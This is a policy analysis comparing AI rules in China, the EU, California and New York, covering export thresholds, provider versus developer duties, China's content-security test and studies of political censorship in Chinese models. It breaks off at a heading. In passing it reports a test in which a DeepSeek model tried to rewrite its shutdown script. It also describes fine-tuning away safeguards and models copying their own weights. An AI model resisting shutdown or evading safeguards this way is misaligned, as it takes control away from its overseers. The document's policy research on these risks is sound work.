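A compute threshold has now appeared in a Chinese proposal too, but for export control. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce text (商务部, 2026) proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, and invites comments until 15 November. Only a temporary registration duty took effect at once, although the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*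 (2026) gives the impression that the restrictions already applied.

Anyone who reads the announcement alone could doubt that it sets thresholds for large models. Its main text has no figure for parameters or compute and leaves the technical scope to an annex. Rong reports that under the annex the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

- compute of at least 10^26 operations;
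- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- ability that ranks in the top ten worldwide.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the 2 trillion figure. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies come with specific technical indicators. So the draft does contain thresholds, though the parameter figure is better corroborated than the compute figure.

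The compute threshold is the same as California's, but most models will probably meet the parameter test first. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used the same share of its parameters per token as V3 would need about 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 already exceed 2 trillion parameters. V4-Pro does not, but its ranking would be enough to bring it under the rules.

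Other tests in the draft ignore size. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explains that companies could not export a model of any size if it was trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence if it was trained on "important data". For agents, the draft would restrict planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and a 90% success rate on the parts. A small distilled system could pass that test, so the test measures capability more directly than anything in the American definitions.

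China's technology export controls apply when technology leaves the country. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) relay the Ministry of Commerce's explanation that installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but giving foreigners access through an app, a website or a programming interface does not. The Interim Measures do the opposite, covering a company that offers an app to the Chinese public but not one that only transfers model weights.

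Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. The duty covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, transferring ownership or control of its Chinese owner to a foreign party, and any other case the ministry specifies. The company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. The announcement does not list safety-test results among the required information.

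DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have registered and since released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an "approval", but the announcement requires only registration. Licences would come later, with the final catalogue.

The ministry's stated reasons sound much like the extinction frame. Its spokesperson warned that tools for generating malicious code could reach non-state groups and threaten "the common security of humanity", and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The draft would ban the export of such tools outright, which fits that concern. But it excludes technology that is already public and would give future open-weight releases a nearly automatic licence. Because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are on the internet,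 a regulator concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse would be strictest about open releases.

Rong's explanation, that the government wants to keep control of valuable technology, is more convincing. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. With the draft catalogue, companies would know in advance which technologies the state intends to protect in this way. This motive also explains why the thresholds apply only to exports. The export rules would never apply to a model trained with 10^27 operations if the company sold it only to Chinese businesses.

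## Who must comply: service providers or model developers

China's duties apply to whoever runs a public AI service, while the American duties apply to whoever trains a sufficiently large model. This difference matters a great deal when a developer publishes a model's weights, because other companies can then alter the model and build services on it. If one company trains a model, keeps the weights private and offers it only through its own app, the difference hardly matters.

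### The three definitions

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 (CSET translation) defines a service provider much as the Interim Measures do, as anyone who offers generative AI to the public through an app, a programming interface or similar means. A company can be a provider without having trained a model. A single chatbot answer can have two providers if one company sells access to a model through a programming interface and another uses it to build the public app.

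California and New York regulate the "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Unlike California, New York exempts universities engaged in academic research. It also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. In California, as Gluck shows, the Attorney General can sue only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report and disclose serious incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

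The EU defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free. A company that commissions a model and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, even though it did not train the model.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider in the EU. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations when the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. But compute is a poor measure of a modification's effect. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the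 original compute, so a firm could remove a model's safeguards without counting as its provider.

### Why the two fears lead to different companies

The operator of a service is the natural target for a regulator worried about political stability, because the operator chooses the audience, sees the questions and answers, and can close an account or the whole service. The Chinese standard draws on all of these powers, requiring providers to detect forbidden input, suspend users who keep entering it, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The Interim Measures also make the provider legally responsible for the chatbot's text as a producer of online content, much as a website is responsible for its own articles.

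Regulating operators is less useful for preventing a mass-casualty attack. One user in ten million is enough to cause the harm, and the operator may not recognise a dangerous question about virology. The developer can test the model before release, keep hazardous material out of the training data and protect the weights from theft. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, a requirement that would serve no purpose for an app company that has never held them.

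A law's purpose only partly explains whom it regulates. Training data affects the political content of a chatbot's answers, so the Chinese standard also regulates training, although it places those duties on the service provider. A company that only runs someone else's model might well notice a customer asking about nerve agents, so a legislator worried about catastrophe could sensibly require it to watch for such requests, but California imposes no such duty.

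### One model, three companies

Suppose that laboratory A trains a model on 70 trillion tokens, using 500 billion parameters per token. Multiplying six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 2.1 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both the EU and the American thresholds. A has more than $500 million in revenue and publishes the weights. Firm B fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on 10 billion tokens of medical text, and publishes the result. Company C runs B's version on its own servers and offers it to the public as a health chatbot. All three do business in China, the EU, California and New York.

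| | China | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the model | No duty under the Interim Measures | Safety framework; registration in New York | Notice to the Commission |
| A publishes the weights | No clear duty | Transparency report; incident reports | Full duties for a model with systemic risk |
| B fine-tunes and republishes | No clear duty | Probably none | None as a model provider |
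| C offers the app | Content rules and filing | None | Rules for AI systems only |

A's position is clearest in the West. Both American states define deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. This covers publishing weights, so A must publish its transparency report before or with the weights. A must also report serious incidents that it discovers, but without logs from C's servers it may never discover them. The AI Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from some paperwork unless the model has systemic risk.

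B's position is less clear in the American states. Both states' laws count A's original training run, so B's version is also a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, the amount of compute that defines a frontier model. B's fine-tuning took only 3 × 10^22 operations, so the natural reading is that B is not a frontier developer. In the EU, B would have had to use 7 × 10^25 operations to become the provider, more than 2,000 times what it used.

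C has the most to do in China, and some of it is impossible. Under the standard, service providers must sample every source of training data, reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and train and examine the people who label the data. C did none of the original training and cannot inspect A's data, but it can test the model's answers, install filters and hire monitors. The standard addresses this problem for purchased training data by barring a provider from using the data unless the seller gives commitments about its source, quality and safety, with supporting documents. It sets no similar condition for downloaded weights, but it does say C should disclose which foundation model it uses.

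In the EU, C has duties as the supplier of an AI system, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. If A had clearly excluded the EU from its release, though, C would count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines once it put its app on the EU market. C would then owe the model developer's duties, even though another company built the model.

### Apps built on a filed model

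In China, if an app directly calls a model the CAC has already accepted for filing, through a programming interface or otherwise, its operator can register with the local CAC office instead of completing a full filing. The app must then display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 generative AI services for filing. Local offices registered 105 apps and functions that year.

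The arrangement saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. It also gives developers a commercial reason to file, since app companies will prefer a model that lets them take the shorter route. C would probably not qualify, because it runs B's altered version rather than the model A filed, if A filed one. A registered app must still follow the content rules, and its operator cannot pass the blame for a forbidden answer to the developer.

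### Weights without a service

The main gap in the provider-based rules is the Chinese laboratory that publishes model weights but runs no service. It offers the public a file that generates nothing until someone else runs it. The standard gives little support to a regulator who argues that publishing a model is itself a way of offering generation to the public. Its rules for models that run on users' own devices assume that the provider activates the service through official channels, updates its keyword filters and security settings, and keeps safety logs. A laboratory cannot do these things for a file that people copy from one another.

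The gap is narrower in practice, because most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots and so have to deal with the CAC. Moonshot AI, for example, runs a subscription service (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). In July it also published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which let other organisations host it. Moonshot must follow the content rules on its own Chinese service, but not when someone else hosts the model abroad.

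Western law covers model developers more clearly than Chinese law does, but it may be hard to enforce against developers abroad. SB 53 does not require the developer to be based in California. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market, and a foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. But a Californian court has little power over a company with no staff or assets in the United States, and many strong Chinese models may fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

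A foreign user who downloads the weights and runs them privately has no duties under any of these rules. If the user fine-tunes the model to write malware, criminal law may apply, but no regulator of AI models or services will have been monitoring the user. Users have already published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

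China's rules are better suited to a foreign model that people in China reach over the internet. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against a service from outside mainland China that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. "Outside" (*jingwai*) includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. If a mainland company builds an app that passes questions to an American model, that company is the provider. It can use the shorter registration route only if the CAC has accepted the American model for filing.

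### Whom it is better to regulate

Service providers are easier to regulate than model developers. They advertise, take payments and appear in app stores, and an official who finds a problem can order them to fix it the same day. The case for regulating providers is strongest for very large models, because few organisations can afford to serve one to millions of people. An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to deploy such a model at a scale that would threaten national security. One objection is that an attacker does not need that scale, since one person can rent a suitable server by the hour and has no customers to attract an inspector's attention.

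The case for regulating developers is that people who download a model's weights do not get the service's safeguards with them. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. The model tried to in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The result concerns one model in one kind of test, but it shows how much of a model's apparent safety can come from the service around it.

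Chinese rules do put some safeguards into the weights. The standard tests the model's answers before any filtering and requires 90% to be free of the listed risks, so a company has to train the model to avoid them. That training remains when someone else downloads the model, but the new user can train it away. TC260's advisers recognised this problem in 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that the second version of TC260's Governance Framework warned that open models would help criminals train malicious ones and that flaws in a base model would spread to models built on it. The framework proposed only to assess such flaws more thoroughly.

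Regulating developers does not solve the problem of open weights either. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor the regulator can control them, so control depends on the decision to publish. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks when making that decision, but it does not let the state block publication. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points to the offensive cyber abilities that DeepSeek-R1 showed in tests and finds significant gaps in the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice as well.

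A regulator could also hold the websites that distribute model weights responsible. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls it untenable that nobody is responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open models. It concedes that the most sophisticated attackers would move to platforms beyond American reach. Host liability would therefore be less effective against hostile states, though it might still stop less capable criminals.

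Each approach covers something the other misses, so a government that cared about both dangers would regulate developers before release and service providers after it. The hard part is deciding when a developer should not release a model at all. China has the most at stake in that decision because its companies release many of the best open models.

### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

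The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, argues that this suggests officials did not see an unacceptable risk in these models. Webster also asks what might change their minds.

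Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers thought Xi Jinping had settled the question in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. But his next point was about security and controllability, and he ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 plan, which predates large language models.

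Webster thinks the Chinese government, though preoccupied with stability, is unlikely to ban open-weight models for fear that dissidents will run uncensored ones at home. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China still has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, and Chinese models carry some political training in their weights. Webster adds that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, but this point is weaker because dissidents could write pamphlets with a small model. The argument about audiences is convincing, and it explains how a system built around public services can tolerate open weights.

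Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. American and British government evaluators rated Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive cyber operations, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. An open Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found long-standing flaws in widely used software, could endanger Chinese systems or damage the country's reputation. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might then judge such models too dangerous to release, as the United States had. Webster is less sure, because an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive, and China's strongest adversaries already have other ways into Chinese systems.

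A laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might also alarm Chinese leaders. Webster points out that they could require developers to remove hazardous training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests, without banning open releases. Removing the data works better for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the model can undo refusal training more easily than they can supply the missing knowledge.

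Officials may also think they have time. Leading Chinese models trail the American ones by about six months, according to the estimate Webster gives, so the Americans should run into new dangers first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This plan is reasonable for dangers that appear suddenly at a new level of capability, but it would not help with a danger that people discover only after a model's weights are public.

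Webster bases these hypotheses on conversations with experts and on what the government has not done, so they are informed guesses. Cheung and Wang go further and say Beijing is converging on tiered control. They cite a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University under which developers would file basic open models, submit frontier models to security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could reveal how to make biological or chemical weapons. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar case for tiers to a Western audience. Under its approach, evaluators would decide at each level of capability whether a release is safe.

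Most of Cheung and Wang's evidence consists of scholars' proposals, which they acknowledge no legislation has adopted. But the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbs on foreign access to the best models, both open and closed, according to a Reuters report that Quartz (2026) summarised. The ministry's October export proposal sorts models by capability and data but places few requirements on open releases. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the flow of open models if it chose.

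The Chinese government has strong reasons to support open models. Cheung and Wang explain that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Open releases also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models and let foreign companies supply computing power that China lacks. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong, Webster and colleagues, nevertheless warned that official support might not last.

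Companies may close their models before the government asks them to. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes to the company's interest in selling cloud services. It returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Webster also thought some developers might decide on their own that a model was too dangerous to publish. In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a hosted service and releasing weights.

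## How China's content-security test works

To prepare a chatbot for filing under GB/T 45654-2025, a company screens its training data, tests the trained model with banks of questions, and monitors the service after launch. The company, or an agency it hires, writes the questions and marks the answers. Officials then run their own tests.

### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the standard, in CSET's translation, lists 31 risks in five groups. The company's test questions must cover all 31, but its keyword list for filtering need only cover the first two groups.

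| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | None |
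| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, danger to physical or mental health | 20 | None |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 20 | None |

None of the 31 items explicitly mentions help with weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or loss of human control, though some of the broader items might partly cover them. The first group ends with any "other content" that laws and regulations prohibit, and the fourth includes endangering someone's health. Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under either.

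But these items cover only what a model writes, and a model could copy itself to another server without producing any illegal text. A company also chooses the questions for each risk, so it could make all 50 questions on "other content" about gambling and ask nothing about weapons.

TC260 once asked companies to consider such dangers. In February 2024 it issued TC260-003, a technical document with the same 31 risks and nearly the same numbers, which became the basis for the national standard. CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), includes a sentence urging caution about AI that might deceive humans or replicate or modify itself. It also tells providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

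That sentence set no test or threshold. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out that the draft national standard of May 2024 left it out, and the final version does not restore it. The deletion probably changed little in practice, but it suggests that the drafters knew about these dangers and still limited the filing test to content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also concludes that China's current measures mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophes.

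### Screening the training data

The 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content applies to each data source, which can be a website, a data seller or an open-source dataset. Such content includes 29 of the 31 risks, all except the two in the last group. The company checks a random sample from each source before and after collecting from it, then filters all the data before training.

Appendix B describes how to check the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The threshold may be higher for software because keyword filters miss things a human reader would notice.

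Under these limits, a collection of a billion documents could be 4% forbidden material, which is 40 million documents. The training data for a model that meets the standard may well include many accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the company still has to train the model in how to respond to questions about it.

The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries. The minimums for each risk add up to 2,500, so the company can choose which risks the other 7,500 cover. The company should update the library at least once a week, which is often enough to add the name of a new scandal while people are still asking about it.

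### Testing the answers

The company then tests the model without the service's filters, using three banks of questions. They must cover every language and type of output the service offers.

| What the company tests | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
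| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question would never give an unacceptable answer, so the standard limits how often a model can refuse legitimate questions. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. A company therefore has to train its chatbot to discuss China acceptably, because a chatbot that avoided the subject would fail.

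The company should update its question banks every month. It must repeat its safety assessment after an important update to the model, although Bit Wise notes that the draft standard barely explained what counts as important.

TC260-003 set the limit for suspending a user at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number, as long as it tells users the rule.

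### What a passing score can hide

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000. The chance that at least one such failure turns up in a random sample of 1,000 prompts is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The company would need a sample of about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A single failure among 1,000 prompts would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would produce the same failure about 1,000 times a day.

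This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts users send. A bank of deliberately sensitive questions will do better at finding problems its writers expected, but may have no chance of finding a problem nobody thought to ask about.

The scoring can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 are about separatism, a model that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 25 of the 50, so the score would be much the same. A model that failed every question on three subjects with 50 questions each, and got the rest right, would still score about 92.5%.

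The refusal test has the same weakness despite its higher pass mark. If 20 of the 500 forbidden questions concern separatism and the model answers all of them, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of these mistakes, which is fewer than the 15 the pass mark allows.

The test does catch a model with no political training. With 50 questions on each risk, a model that failed every question in the first group would lose 20 points and fail. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch the narrower failures too, but the standard does not set one.

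### Why the test suits the stability frame

A sample of 1,000 answers is enough to estimate a model's average performance well. If 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, the sampled score will usually fall within two percentage points of that rate. This is useful to a regulator who thinks harm grows with the number of bad answers that reach the public.

A test that tolerates some failures is a reasonable tool because few individual answers matter much. If a chatbot answers ten million questions a day, 1% of them touch on a listed risk, and it handles 10% of those badly, the public receives 10,000 bad answers a day. Reducing the failure rate to 2% removes 8,000 of them. The service's filters can catch some of the rest, and its monitoring staff can correct the model when a new problem appears.

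The fit is imperfect because a screenshot of one insulting answer about a national leader could reach millions of people. The stricter pass mark for refusals may partly reflect this concern, but it still allows one failure in 20.

A tolerance of one in 20 would be useless for a mass-casualty weapon. If each request for usable instructions had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting them at least once. A determined person would also rephrase the question or invent a cover story. Bit Wise points out that the standard does not require testers to try such tricks, although a separate Chinese standard on machine-learning security covers adversarial attacks.

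### What Chinese models do with political questions

Researchers have used their own questions to test Chinese models on political subjects. The results show what kind of answers Chinese companies' models give under the rules, but not whether a model would pass the official test.

The clearest evidence on refusals comes from Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

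Besides regulation, training data may also lead a model to repeat official views. Chinese websites have been censored for decades, so a model that learns from them may pick up those views without anyone intending it. Waight and co-authors (2026) found that state-coordinated Chinese media can influence even models that China does not regulate.

Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations. If training data alone caused the refusals, the language of the question should matter most, but the gap between Chinese and English prompts was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill is an unlikely cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins might instead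 explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. The evidence supports a large role for regulation but does not rule out the other explanations.

Refusals are rare outside sensitive subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed several models from July to September that year and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Most of its refusals were on subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. The standard requires roughly this behaviour, with firm refusals on a few subjects and answers on the rest. But DeepSeek can draw the boundary crudely. It refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

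Models from outside China also refuse questions about politicians. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. Two Russian models had very high refusal rates in Russian, and Google's Gemini app also refused often because of its safety filters.

#### From refusing to reframing

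A model can also follow the official line without refusing to answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Across 21,708 trials, they showed the models politically sensitive pictures or named the subjects in text. Two other AI models then judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject, for example by calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

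The results for four successive generations of Qwen were striking:

| Model | Official framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

The standard gives companies a reason to move in this direction, because a refusal to discuss China's political system counts against them and a fluent answer that repeats the official position does not. Yang and colleagues treat the training-centre answer as a distortion, but a Chinese examiner would probably accept it.

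However, they did not test whether the standard caused the change. The four Qwen models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture. Official framing is harder to judge than refusal. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals but much less on which ones advanced the official account. The AI judges missed more than half of the cases that at least two experts identified, so the true rates may be higher.

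Official framing also varied with the language of the prompt, appearing in 16% of responses to Chinese prompts and 6% of responses to English ones across all nine models. The two non-Chinese models showed the same pattern at lower rates, which supports the view that training data explains part of the effect.

#### Differences between companies

Chinese companies under the same rules get very different results. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts supporting 50 uncontroversial political claims and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They used four versions of each request, all in English.

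DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted the uncontroversial claims 96% of the time and the critical ones only 18% of the time, a drop of 78 percentage points. The drop was 64 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was only 7 points for Zhipu's GLM 5.2, compared with 14 to 18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

Quelle and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter rather than a Chinese public service, so GLM's result does not mean that Zhipu breaks the rules. A company can run stricter filters at home than abroad. The result does show that a Chinese developer can offer foreign users a model with little of this filtering, so the companies whose models showed large drops may be doing more than the law requires.

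Some of the filtering happens outside the model. Moonshot's programming interface blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before Kimi K3 could answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek-R1 that used 646 sensitive topics, recorded similar cases in which DeepSeek's interface returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

Even two models from one company can differ in what they censor. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and found that DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier, censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to the rules, which were the same for both models.

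### How strictly officials apply the standard

On paper, the standard became less strict in 2025. The earlier version, TC260-003, put its pass marks in the main text and made its list of risks part of the requirements. The Chinese text of the new version, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both appendices as informative, so they are not part of the requirements. The main text keeps the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers, but the size of the question banks, the refusal marks and the 4,000-item data check appear only as reference methods.

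Bit Wise reports that provincial offices of the CAC often require higher scores than the written standard. It says this is why NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

The Wall Street Journal reported even larger numbers in July 2024, in an article quoted by Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The Journal's sources said the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These accounts predate the national standard, so current requirements may differ.

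Companies take the test seriously enough to pay for help. When the standard was still a draft, industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost every developer ran its own tests. In December 2025, Stu Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass.

The CAC also checks services that are already open. Between April and July 2025, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. In its account of the results in Beijing, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its blocking of political and pornographic content. The authorities reported removing 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Magzter.

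Enforcement is probably weakest for training data. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting intellectual property are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. In April 2024, Alibaba argued for looser controls on training data, with more of the restrictions applied to output. Officials may have ended up close to that position, because they can question a chatbot through a test account but cannot easily inspect a billion documents.

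## How dangerous-capability testing works under Western laws

The Western laws rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, at its best, help with or carry out a catastrophic act, whereas China's filing test measures how a chatbot usually answers. Developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations themselves and describe their approach in their frontier safety frameworks.

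### What a safety framework must contain

In California and New York, a framework deals with the weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control named in the definition of catastrophic risk. For the EU, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more severe;
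- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the developer's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies after testing, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. The developer must say how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),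 which contains the amended text of RAISE, lists the same ten but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so New York officials should find it easier to object to a vague answer.

| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own, but they must be measurable and include one the model has not reached |
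| Evaluations | No required method | State-of-the-art methods, usually with independent evaluators as well |
| Safeguards | Developer describes them | Must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them |
| Security of weights | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | Must resist insiders and a defined team of outside attackers |

The Code is most specific about security. A signatory must be able to keep out a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects, and for the risk that a model copies its own weights. The Code lists measures including 256-bit encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the weights, but a signatory can substitute others that achieve the same ends. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights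 are already public, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

Under the Code, evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. If a company searches early and still finds no qualified outside evaluators, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the added uncertainty.

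The Code leaves the most important standard, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. A signatory writes its own criteria, justifies them and adds a safety margin. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable under those criteria. The American laws have no equivalent rule. New York's legislature originally voted to ban deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final amendments removed the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Since the states hold a company to its published framework, a company with strict thresholds takes on more legal risk than one with lax thresholds.

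### A test of biological assistance

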